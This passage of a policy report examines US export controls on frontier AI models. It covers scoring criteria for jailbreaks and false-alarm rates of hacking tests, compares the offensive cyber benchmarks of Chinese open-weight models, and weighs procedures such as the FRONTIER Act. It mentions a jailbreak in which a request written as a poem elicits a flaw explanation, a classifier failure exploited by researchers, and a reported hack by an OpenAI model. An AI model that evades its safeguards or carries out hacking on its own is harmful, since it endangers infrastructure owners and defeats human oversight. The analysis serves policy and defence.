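Anthropic's proposal scores tricks for getting around a model's safeguards on four criteria, including ease of use and discoverability, but it does not say how to combine the scores or where the danger line is. Suppose Fable will explain an old, well-known flaw in a brand of printer if the request is written as a poem. The trick is easy to use and, once it is on social media, easy to find, but the explanation is no better than a search engine's and the trick works for nothing else. Suppose a second trick takes an expert a week to set up but unlocks help with attacks on power stations, banks and phone networks that no other model can give. It scores low on ease and discoverability but very high on the other two criteria, and most people would worry more about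 it than about the first.

The Amazon report on Fable shows both the value and the limits of the criteria. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the capability gain was close to zero, but the officials were worried about breadth. If both sides had used these terms on June 12, they could have seen that they disagreed about something testers could investigate. However, testers can only show that a technique unlocks the attacks they have tried, and can't easily show that it unlocks nothing else.

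Two of the scores can also change even if the model doesn't. Discoverability rises when someone posts the technique online, and capability gain falls when a competitor releases an equally good model. An official would have to record the date of each score and the models used for comparison.

A regulator could use the four criteria now as a list of questions to answer before acting, which would improve on a letter that gives no technical reasons. But the criteria are not ready to serve as a legal threshold. They have no numerical scale, and the companies drafting them have an interest in a lenient one because the companies would be scoring flaws in their own products. A regulator would also need other evidence for an export decision, because the criteria measure how useful a jailbreak is to an attacker and don't cover who is likely to use it.

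### How many alarms would be false?

Even a fairly accurate test can produce a lot of false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose officials test 20 models and 2 of them are dangerous. The test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average, the results would look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Harmless | 1.8 | 16.2 | 18 |
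| Total | 3.6 | 16.4 | 20 |

Half of the models the test flags are harmless, so an official who hears that the test is "90% accurate" would be wrong to conclude that a flagged model is 90% likely to be dangerous. The test is much more reliable for clearing models, because only about 1% of those it doesn't flag are dangerous.

The likelihood that a flagged model is dangerous depends heavily on which models officials choose to test. If 10 of 20 tested models were dangerous, and the test flagged 9 of them and 1 harmless model, a flagged model would be 90% likely to be dangerous. This is a good reason to test only the most advanced models, which training compute can help identify.

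Officials could also retest the flagged models with a different test of the same quality. If the two tests made their mistakes independently, 90% of the models flagged twice would be dangerous. Running Zero Energy twice would not meet that condition, because the same router would be misconfigured both times.

Nobody knows the true error rates for hacking tests, which depend on what counts as "dangerous". The Zero Energy test seems very unlikely to flag a model that can't hack at all. Its false alarms would be for models that can take over an undefended network but would do little harm to a defended one. Officials could reduce these false alarms by adding human defenders to the test, but defenders differ in skill, so the results would be harder to repeat.

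### Waiting for certainty also has a cost

Waiting for better tests is also risky, because a government can't undo the damage if someone steals a dangerous model's weights in the meantime. The tests may not catch up with the models, either. The leading models took less than eight months to go from first beating AISI's weakly defended network to beating its hardened one.

OpenAI acted before tests had settled whether its Astra model met the company's "Critical" threshold. That threshold covers models that can, with little or no human direction, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened systems or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that early tests meant it "cannot rule out" that level, and it responded by testing its safeguards and security more heavily. AISI's later results supported the Critical rating for both GPT-6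 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

How sure officials need to be that a model is dangerous before restricting it depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that restricting a harmless model would cost its developer and customers $200 million, and that leaving a dangerous one unrestricted would do $1 billion of damage. If a flagged model is 50% likely to be dangerous, the expected cost is $100 million if officials restrict it and $500 million if they don't. They should restrict it, despite the 50% chance that it is harmless. With these figures, restriction is worthwhile whenever the chance that a model is dangerous is above one in six.

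The same reasoning can support a milder response, such as extra tests of a product's safeguards. These might cost a few million dollars, so officials could justify asking for them on fairly weak evidence. A worldwide ban that takes a model away from hospitals and security teams needs much stronger evidence, partly because some of those users would have used the model to fix the flaws that attackers exploit.

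The calculation also assumes that the restriction would prevent the damage. If attackers could get similar help from another model, restricting the flagged one would prevent far less damage at the same cost.

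## Do controls work when similar models are available elsewhere?

If a Swiss firm makes a pump as good as the Ohio company's, an American licence requirement does little to keep such pumps from a hostile army. The army buys the Swiss pump, the Ohio company loses the sale, and the Swiss firm has more money for its next design. The same can happen faster with AI models because a customer can download a rival's weights without waiting for a shipment.

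Within days of the June 12 order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and, according to Lawfare, marketed it by promising borderless access. Z.ai must have been preparing the release before the order, so the order did not cause it, but it gave the company a good selling point. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that Commerce's reversal showed how hard the order was to sustain while other developers offered comparable capabilities. That may be right, though Lutnick withdrew the order only after Anthropic had added a classifier and made promises.

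ECRA directs officials to consider whether some controls will work, and the EAR contain a procedure for deciding when foreign supply has made a control ineffective.

### The foreign availability procedure

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, part 768 of the EAR, sets four conditions. All of them must hold before the Secretary of Commerce can find that an item has "foreign availability" to a country:

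1. The country makes the item itself or can get it from a third country.
2. The source is outside US jurisdiction.
3. There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective. For a country such as China, that means enough to meet its military needs.
4. The item is of comparable quality, judged by its function, technical approach, performance and other key characteristics.

A company has 90 days to invoke the procedure after BIS refuses it a licence on national security grounds. Anyone can ask BIS at any time to remove a control altogether. The applicant supplies evidence, such as a foreign manufacturer's catalogue, and BIS seeks more from the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. The Secretary of Commerce then has four months to decide.

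If the Secretary finds foreign availability, the Secretary removes the control or approves the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse or the president overrides the finding. A president who overrides it must negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to end the availability. For a Chinese open-weight model, that would mean asking the Chinese government to stop a company from publishing it.

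It is unclear whether anyone has ever used the procedure for an AI model. BIS must announce each assessment in the *Federal Register*, and none appears in the public accounts of the June order. The procedure would also have been a poor fit for that order, because it covers only items under national security controls, a specific category in the EAR, and compares a foreign product with the characteristics in a Commerce Control List entry. Commerce restricted Fable 5 by letter, under a rule about end users, so there was no entry to compare a foreign product with.

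The text is also outdated. It still cites the statute that ECRA replaced and a Cold War export control group that dissolved in 1994, and it lists Estonia among the "controlled countries".

The four conditions are still a sensible way to assess a model. Suppose an American company wants to sell its weights abroad and points to a Chinese model that anyone can download. The first two conditions are easy to meet. The third is almost as easy, because a file can be copied without limit, though the buyer needs chips to run it. Most of the argument would be about whether the models are of comparable quality, and the government's best public evidence on quality comes from CAISI.

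### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models since 2025. The first covered DeepSeek's models, which NIST said lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Lutnick said in the announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

| Date of evaluation | Model | CAISI's main finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | DeepSeek models | Behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
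| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the frontier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot), hacking only | Well below the best US models, but above GLM-5.2 |

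To estimate how far a model lags behind American models, CAISI combines its results on many tests into one score and checks when American models reached that score. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the lower-scoring model has a 50% chance, the higher-scoring one has about a 91% chance.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also gives results on individual tests. These are some of them, in per cent:

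| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on known browser flaws) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
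| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The tests in the last two rows can't show a gap between the models because every model gets nearly full marks on them. PortBench is more informative because CAISI keeps its tasks private, so no developer can have trained on them. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as Mythos Preview. Z.ai had placed its model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test of its own.

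Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) gives the average for the top American models as 76.2%. The most serious result on ExploitBench is an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target. The top American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it for none.

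On The Last Ones, AISI's weakly defended network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. An open-weight developer therefore took only about three months to match Mythos Preview's first success, though K3 did not succeed reliably.

These comparisons probably overstate the gap slightly. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on the American models but tested the Chinese models with their trained refusals intact, though anyone with the weights can remove them. The K3 estimate is less certain than the others because its overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone.

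### How wide is the gap in late 2026?

CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, so an outside estimate is a useful check. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Like CAISI, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 did only as well as Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025.

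The best independent measurement of the gap in hacking ability between closed and open-weight models is still AISI's. If that gap still holds, people will be able to download a model between March and June 2027 that is about as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November. This is a rough guess, and AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

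The gap may be almost gone in ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from October, reports that the new K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. But Moonshot chose the test conditions, and GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy suggests that a model can score below K3.1 Pro on this test and still be excellent at hacking.

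### What a wide or narrow gap means for a control

The case for a control is stronger when the gap between the controlled models and those available elsewhere is wider. The gap in months indicates how long a control could matter, while the gap in scores indicates how much it would protect in the meantime. K3 was a few months behind the best American models and had less than half their ExploitBench score, so a control on those models could have protected a lot, but only for a short time.

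The answer also depends on which product Commerce wants to control. Mythos 5 gives approved users its full hacking ability, and no open-weight model that CAISI had tested by the summer came close to the best American models. That is a good reason to keep Mythos 5 from hostile governments. The case for controlling Fable 5 is weaker because it passes requests for hacking help to Claude Opus 4.8. That model scored 38% on ExploitBench with its outer safeguards off, not far above K3's 32%. As long as Fable's classifiers catch these requests, a foreign hacker who loses access to Fable can download K3 as a fairly good substitute.

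The June dispute was about a case where the classifiers had failed. Anthropic found that Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7 could do the same work that Amazon's researchers got out of Fable. This is good evidence of foreign availability for that work, but not for everything the underlying model can do.

Because the results vary so much by subject, an official who wants a control can cite exploit writing, while a company that wants to sell can cite mathematics. A finding about the gap between models is therefore of little use for an export decision unless it concerns the ability that worries the government.

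### Why nobody can recall published weights

Commerce can't solve the problem by extending its controls to open-weight models. The EAR exclude published software and technology, and the AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights too. Many of these models are also foreign. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) describes most of the capable ones as Chinese.

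Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), so even a law that covered them would come too late. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours, but no one could do that to K3, because anyone who downloaded the weights that day can keep a copy on a private computer and pass it on. They can also train the copy to stop refusing requests, and Moonshot can't ban their account, add a filter or see what the model is doing.

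Beijing could still stop Chinese developers from releasing their next models openly. In July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for security and "controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. If China did restrict open releases, foreign buyers might lose their best substitute for American models, and a US export control that had been pointless could become useful. But Chinese military intelligence would presumably still have access to Chinese models, including unpublished ones.

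### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, and its weights became public on November 4. Before publishing the model, the company tried to make it worse at hacking.

Moonshot noticed that the model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. It attributed this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later stage, when the model learns by trial and error. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot removed this material from both stages for the open release but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

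Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the version Moonshot released solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's open-weight model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

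The cuts had a real but small effect. They reduced the model's gain over K3 by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57 points it would have gained without them. Someone could try to restore the lost ability by training the published weights on security material, which is not hard to find.

Moonshot's reasoning resembles the foreign availability test. It didn't want open weights to extend what anyone in the world could do, and it says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By its own figures, the released version is slightly worse at this kind of hacking than V4.1-Flash, so a hacker who has V4.1-Flash gains little from adding K3.1 Pro. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have been better.

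Maier points out that outsiders can't check the comparison with closed models because it uses Moonshot's internal test. However, they can now test the weights themselves. If CAISI or AISI confirmed that the model is even roughly this good at writing exploits, Commerce would find it much harder to justify a control on an American model of similar ability. The result would also show how quickly such findings go out of date, since K3.1 Pro came out just over three months after K3, less time than the Secretary has to decide on a foreign availability request.

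### Distillation

A foreign company can also narrow the gap by training on the American models' own answers, which a control on weights doesn't prevent.

Distillation on a useful scale can be hard to notice. Suppose a company opens 1,000 accounts under false names and asks 50 questions a day from each, about as many as a busy programmer might. After 20 days it has a million answers. That could be enough to improve an existing model's programming or reasoning, though it is far too little text to train a large model from scratch.

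There is little evidence of how much this happens. In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models through a platform designed to avoid detection, and of using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that such attacks could lead to sanctions or a place on the Entity List, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). The Entity List is Commerce's list of foreign companies that need special licences to receive American goods. The accusation concerns Moonshot's methods and does not show how much of K3's ability came from American models' answers.

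In a joint letter against banning open weights, more than 25 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, disputed the charge that Moonshot had built Kimi on stolen material. CEPA, a think tank, reports that they described distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, as a technique every major lab uses, and wanted the government to deal with unlawful copying separately. Many of these companies have an interest in the outcome because they sell chips or services to people who run open models. They are right, though, that distillation isn't always theft, since a developer can distil its own models or those whose licences allow it.

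The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weak at writing exploits. This is plausible, because American providers block many requests for hacking help, so a company that copied their models' answers would get few good examples of it. But Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's later improvement in hacking to its own training. If that is right, Chinese developers can acquire the ability without copying American models, and a ban on foreign access would slow them less than its supporters hope.

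American providers could supply better evidence by publishing how many suspicious accounts they closed, how many answers those accounts received and what the questions were about. Researchers could then train two copies of an open model, one with a similar number of distilled answers and one without, and compare them.

A narrow gap is an argument against controlling access if Chinese developers caught up by themselves. But if they caught up mainly by distillation, tighter restrictions on access might widen the gap again, even if they fell well short of a ban.

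### Where controls can still reach

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints, places in the supply chain that would-be users can't easily bypass.

For a Chinese open-weight model, the most obvious thing to control is the chips that developers need to train it and users need to run it. The US has strong legal control over many of these chips, and the November rule on data centres covers the kind of remote use that Kratsios alleged in Thailand.

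Chip controls do more to limit the training of AI models than their use. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each weight takes up one byte, the model needs 2,800 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so about 20 chips could hold the model. That rules out most amateurs with a home computer, but not a military intelligence service. Running a model can be cheap. AISI estimated that a long attack on one of its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Chip controls could still limit how many such attacks someone runs at once.

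Another option is to act before a model's weights are published. Commerce could require a licence to transfer an American developer's closed weights, and good security would keep thieves from publishing them. Neither measure would affect Moonshot. An Entity List designation could make it harder for Moonshot to buy American goods, but it would not remove existing copies of K3.

Khawam's general point seems right, and it counts against the way Commerce acted in June. Controls on a hosted American model can withhold only the abilities that no downloadable model has. For other abilities, officials would do better to focus on chips and large-scale distillation.

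### What is a delay worth?

Defenders of export controls can reply that even a temporary control can be useful. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, finds that chip controls can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership. Just Security also accepts that controls may gain time, but doubts that they can succeed when open-weight releases spread new methods around the world. But a delay may be enough if the aim is to keep hospitals and power stations safe for the next few months.

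AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a similar model.

How much a delay helps therefore depends on what defenders do during it. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and an equally good open-weight model will appear in five months. If defenders have access to the new model and fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month, about 440 will be left when the open-weight model appears. If they don't have access and fix only 3% each month, about 860 will be left.

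By this standard, the June control started badly because it took both models away from American defenders as well as foreign attackers. The limited return of Mythos 5 on June 26 fit the argument for delay much better, but it still left out most foreign defenders, including those who maintain software that Americans use.

To judge the value of a delay, officials would need to know how long it took for an equally capable model to appear elsewhere. CAISI could measure this by giving each new open-weight model the same tests as the controlled one. Officials would also need to know whether hostile governments actually lacked such a model in the meantime, and only the intelligence agencies are likely to have evidence of that. The Treasury's planned clearinghouse for software flaws could count how many flaws defenders fixed with the controlled model's help and how quickly they fixed them.

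Judging the controls also requires evidence of how much business they cost exporters. Z.ai's marketing shows that a competitor saw an opportunity in June, but not that it won any customers. Anthropic and its resellers could show how many foreign customers left after the shutdown and how many came back. If most returned within weeks, a short control costs exporters less than they fear. If they stayed with a model that they can run on their own computers and that American officials cannot switch off, even 18 days of controls cost exporters a lot of business.

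## What procedure could link assessments to controls?

A control that would protect defenders for only a few months does little good if officials spend those months deciding whether to impose it. But if they decide in a day on little evidence, they may take a useful model away from hospitals and security teams without any benefit. The table compares five procedures and uses the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, as the example of a new statute.

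| Procedure | Who assesses the model | Standard | Who decides | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Nobody has to, though Commerce can ask CAISI | Usually an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence | Commerce | Hours | The company can apply for a licence and appeal a refusal |
| Temporary 0Y521 entry | Commerce, Defense and State, by any method | A significant military or intelligence advantage, turned into technical parameters | Commerce, if Defense and State agree | Weeks or months | As for a letter |
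| Section 4817 rule after public comment | Several agencies, using intelligence and public information | Essential to national security, after considering foreign development, domestic effects and likely success | The agencies identify the technology and Commerce sets the control | A year or more | As for a letter, and the public can object beforehand |
| Threshold from the classified benchmark | NSA | A secret score | The NSA's director sets the threshold and Commerce would impose the control | About 30 days | None against the NSA's finding |
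| FRONTIER Act | Commerce, and licensed private verifiers for the largest developers | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | Hours | An expedited hearing, then a federal court |

The times given for a 0Y521 entry and a section 4817 rule are rough estimates because ECRA sets no timetable for either. The classified threshold confers no legal power, so Commerce would still need a letter or a list entry to restrict exports of every model that crossed it.

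### Why officials like letters

If an intelligence agency learns that Russian hackers have opened accounts with an American developer, Commerce can't wait for a public comment period, and publishing the evidence might expose its source. A letter to the developer avoids both problems. It also burdens one company instead of a whole industry, and Commerce can withdraw it as quickly as it sent it.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, is sceptical of the alternative, which is to write more regulations. At the July hearing, Rep. Keith Self asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation does not equate "to more national security", according to S&P Global. The AI Diffusion Rule gives his view some support, since BIS consulted other agencies for about a year before issuing it and then never enforced it. But Kessler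 also expected the government to write more rules on frontier model releases, so he was not arguing that it should rely on letters permanently.

At the same hearing, Rep. Gregory Meeks objected that private letters were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. As a result, a developer can't prepare. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote in June that even the administration did not seem to know what a company must do before officials would accept the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, blamed a failure to hire experts in advance and called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS.

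Secret decisions also make favouritism hard to detect. In a hypothetical example from the Center for American Progress, the administration quietly lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but refuses the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported anything like this, but outsiders would struggle to notice it because there are no published criteria for "trusted partners".

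The need for speed explains why Commerce might restrict a model before it can set out its reasons, but not why it should never have to give them. The June control lasted 18 days, which was long enough for Commerce to write a finding, remove any secret sources, and show it to Anthropic and Congress.

### What a published rule would add

Mayer Brown suggests that a 0Y521 entry would give all developers a common understanding of which thresholds worry the government. The entry's one-year term also suits AI models fairly well, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by only a few months. At renewal, BIS could check whether the entry still protected anything. Commerce would also have to persuade two other departments before adding an entry, which it did not have to do in June.

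Only the section 4817 process requires officials to consider whether a control would work and how it would affect American developers. Public comments would help them do this. For example, a security company could report how many foreign engineers it employs. Cremean argues that any AI control should be narrow and should balance security against economic cost. A process that collects this evidence is more likely to produce such a control.

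This process may be too slow. AISI's hardest hacking test took five months to build, and one of the first models tested succeeded on every attempt. Commerce could act faster if the agencies had already identified a broad class of models and taken comments on it. It could then send an interim letter about a new model in that class the same day, on much firmer legal ground than it had in June.

### Could the classified benchmark serve as the export threshold?

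The benchmark is meant to measure the ability that officials worried about in June, and the NSA knows how skilled attackers work. The benchmark's weakness as an export rule is that it is secret.

The government has given little sign that it will publish even the general framework around the benchmark. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on October 30 the government told the advocacy group Protect Democracy that all 30 records it had found on the subject were exempt from disclosure. BIS is one of the defendants in the case. The records total 60 pages and include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. That document is probably too short to contain the benchmark's tasks, which are the part the government has the strongest reason to keep secret.

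ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks President Trump to publish the framework but accepts that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* offers a reasonable division, in which officials would keep the tests classified but publish a screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review them. Training compute would be good enough for this screen.

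The three questions Conner asked about the framework in October would matter more if its threshold triggered export controls. A developer would need to know which models the framework covers to know whether it needs a licence. If only some companies can read the framework, only they can plan their foreign sales around it. Conner's question about sharing models with foreign governments has a partial answer, because Britain's AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release. If OpenAI takes part in the framework, then the framework does not forbid all such sharing.

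### Who should do the testing?

On October 9, the Federation of American Scientists published a memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu with two proposals. One would separate the people who run the tests from the NSA, which helps write the tests and decides what the results mean. The other would set public criteria for choosing trusted partners, who are currently chosen without explanation.

Under the testing proposal, the Defense Department would give the job to federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Universities or nonprofits run these centres with government money, and their contracts limit outside work, so AI companies can't become important customers. The full memo, reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, describes the steps:

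1. The agencies named in Executive Order 14409 write the classified benchmark, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a centre.
3. The centre tests the model in isolation and keeps full logs.
4. The centre reports that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined", and explains its methods and the limits of the result.
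5. The NSA's director makes the final decision with the report in hand.

The "undetermined" verdict is a good idea, because a model that fails a hacking test may still be dangerous with better tools or a larger budget. The written report matters even more, because if the director overruled the centre, a congressional committee would have a record of the disagreement to ask about.

Liu estimates that 15 to 30 evaluations in the first year would cost $30 million to $75 million, or $1 million to $5 million each. That is little compared with the cost of wrongly shutting down a major product. The centres would be independent of AI companies but less independent of the government, because the Defense Department funds them and the NSA is part of that department. The memo concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated".

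NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after a comment period. An applicant would have to show that it does important work for critical infrastructure, can protect its access to the model and logs its use of the model. A commercial relationship with the developer could not be grounds for selection. Liu cites the precedent of CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which never published clear membership criteria and drew its first members largely from the biggest technology and security companies. Commerce could use the same criteria for export licences, since the June 26 exemption for Mythos 5 was also a list of approved users.

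Liu argues against leaving the testing to CAISI because its budget is too small for this many tests in 30 days and it is not a national security agency. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes strengthening CAISI as the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. The budget is the stronger of Liu's two objections, but Congress could increase it. CAISI already tests models in classified environments, so secrecy is less of an obstacle than Liu's memo suggests. CAISI is also in the same department as BIS, which is an advantage for export decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes giving Commerce its own federally funded centre, whose technical work would include support for export decisions.

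None of these proposals would require BIS to read a test report before it sends a letter, so that requirement would have to be added separately.

### The case for a new statute

Three days after the June letter, Rozenshtein argued that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must first set meaningful standards and a defined process. His reason was that Commerce had acted without a standard, on "contested technical facts and personality conflicts." Better testing would help with the facts, but only a law can require an unwilling administration to use the tests.

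Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a law days before the letter arrived. In an essay quoted by Rozenshtein, he wrote that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model if third-party assessment shows unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic might benefit from such a law, because large developers can afford assessments more easily than small ones. But he was asking for a power that officials could also use against Anthropic's own products, which makes his position more credible than a request to be left alone.

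The FRONTIER Act comes close to what both of them describe. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, and it went to two House committees (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Obernolte had signed the June letter asking Lutnick for the evidence against Fable.

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons (including cyber weapons), serious harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control.

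A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the company a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. The order would have to state the criteria for lifting it and any correction that would solve the problem. Under this procedure, Anthropic would have known on June 12 what it had to do to get Fable back. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, and that the company could then go to a federal court in Washington.

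The bill has several gaps:

- The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a finding only if the department has published methods that bear on it. A Secretary who publishes no methods therefore needs no assessment.
- It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials could raise that figure but not lower it, although better training methods will keep producing dangerous models with less computing.
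- It would be the only federal route for restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter cited diversion to military intelligence, so a Secretary who wanted to avoid a hearing might still be able to send a letter on that ground.
- An Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, but *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the office rests on a single line in the definitions.

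The bill's high bar for action has also drawn criticism. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* observes that the government could see a lot but act only on large events. A high bar seems right for emergency shutdowns, but it leaves out quieter harms, such as a foreign intelligence service using a model to steal documents for years. Export controls would remain the more natural tool for those harms.

Other bills would put the decision elsewhere. Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that Lieu unveiled the bill after a hack by an OpenAI model. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, even for models in which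 nobody had found a problem.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had published no text by mid-September and that there was a dispute over who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. These bills and the Remote Access Security Act will all lapse if the current Congress does not pass them.

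### Should the government leave models alone?

Others doubt that the government needs any power to restrict models. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, argued in May that voluntary testing by CAISI is enough, and that officials with coercive powers could block a model until its developer made political concessions. A month later, RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models.

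Some people who take this view would keep the controls on chips, which are physical goods that officials can count and track. Cremean's conclusion that many controls on AI software would be ineffective supports part of this position, but Cremean also finds only limited benefits in hardware controls and wants regulators to keep AI software under review. Khawam argues for controlling chokepoints such as chips, but the argument concerns open-weight models and does not rule out controls on closed ones.

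This is the best policy for any ability that foreign users can already download. It is weaker for a model well ahead of every open one. Even if voluntary testing showed that such a model was dangerous, its developer could still release it. Chip controls would not stop foreign customers from using it as a hosted service, because it would run on the provider's chips.

### One model under five procedures

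Suppose a company in Seattle trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and the model crosses the NSA's threshold. CAISI attacks the model's safeguards for four weeks without getting any dangerous help. Researchers expect an open-weight model of similar ability in five months. The company wants to sell access worldwide from servers in the United States and keep a second copy of the weights in its own data centre in Ireland.

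If the government used a letter, the result would depend on the official who issued it. The safeguards make it hard for a Russian officer with a customer account to learn anything useful, but they would not stop a thief who copied the weights in Ireland. A careful official would therefore not restrict the hosted product and would ask about security at the data centre, but another could impose a worldwide licence requirement, as Lutnick did in June, without considering the open-weight model.

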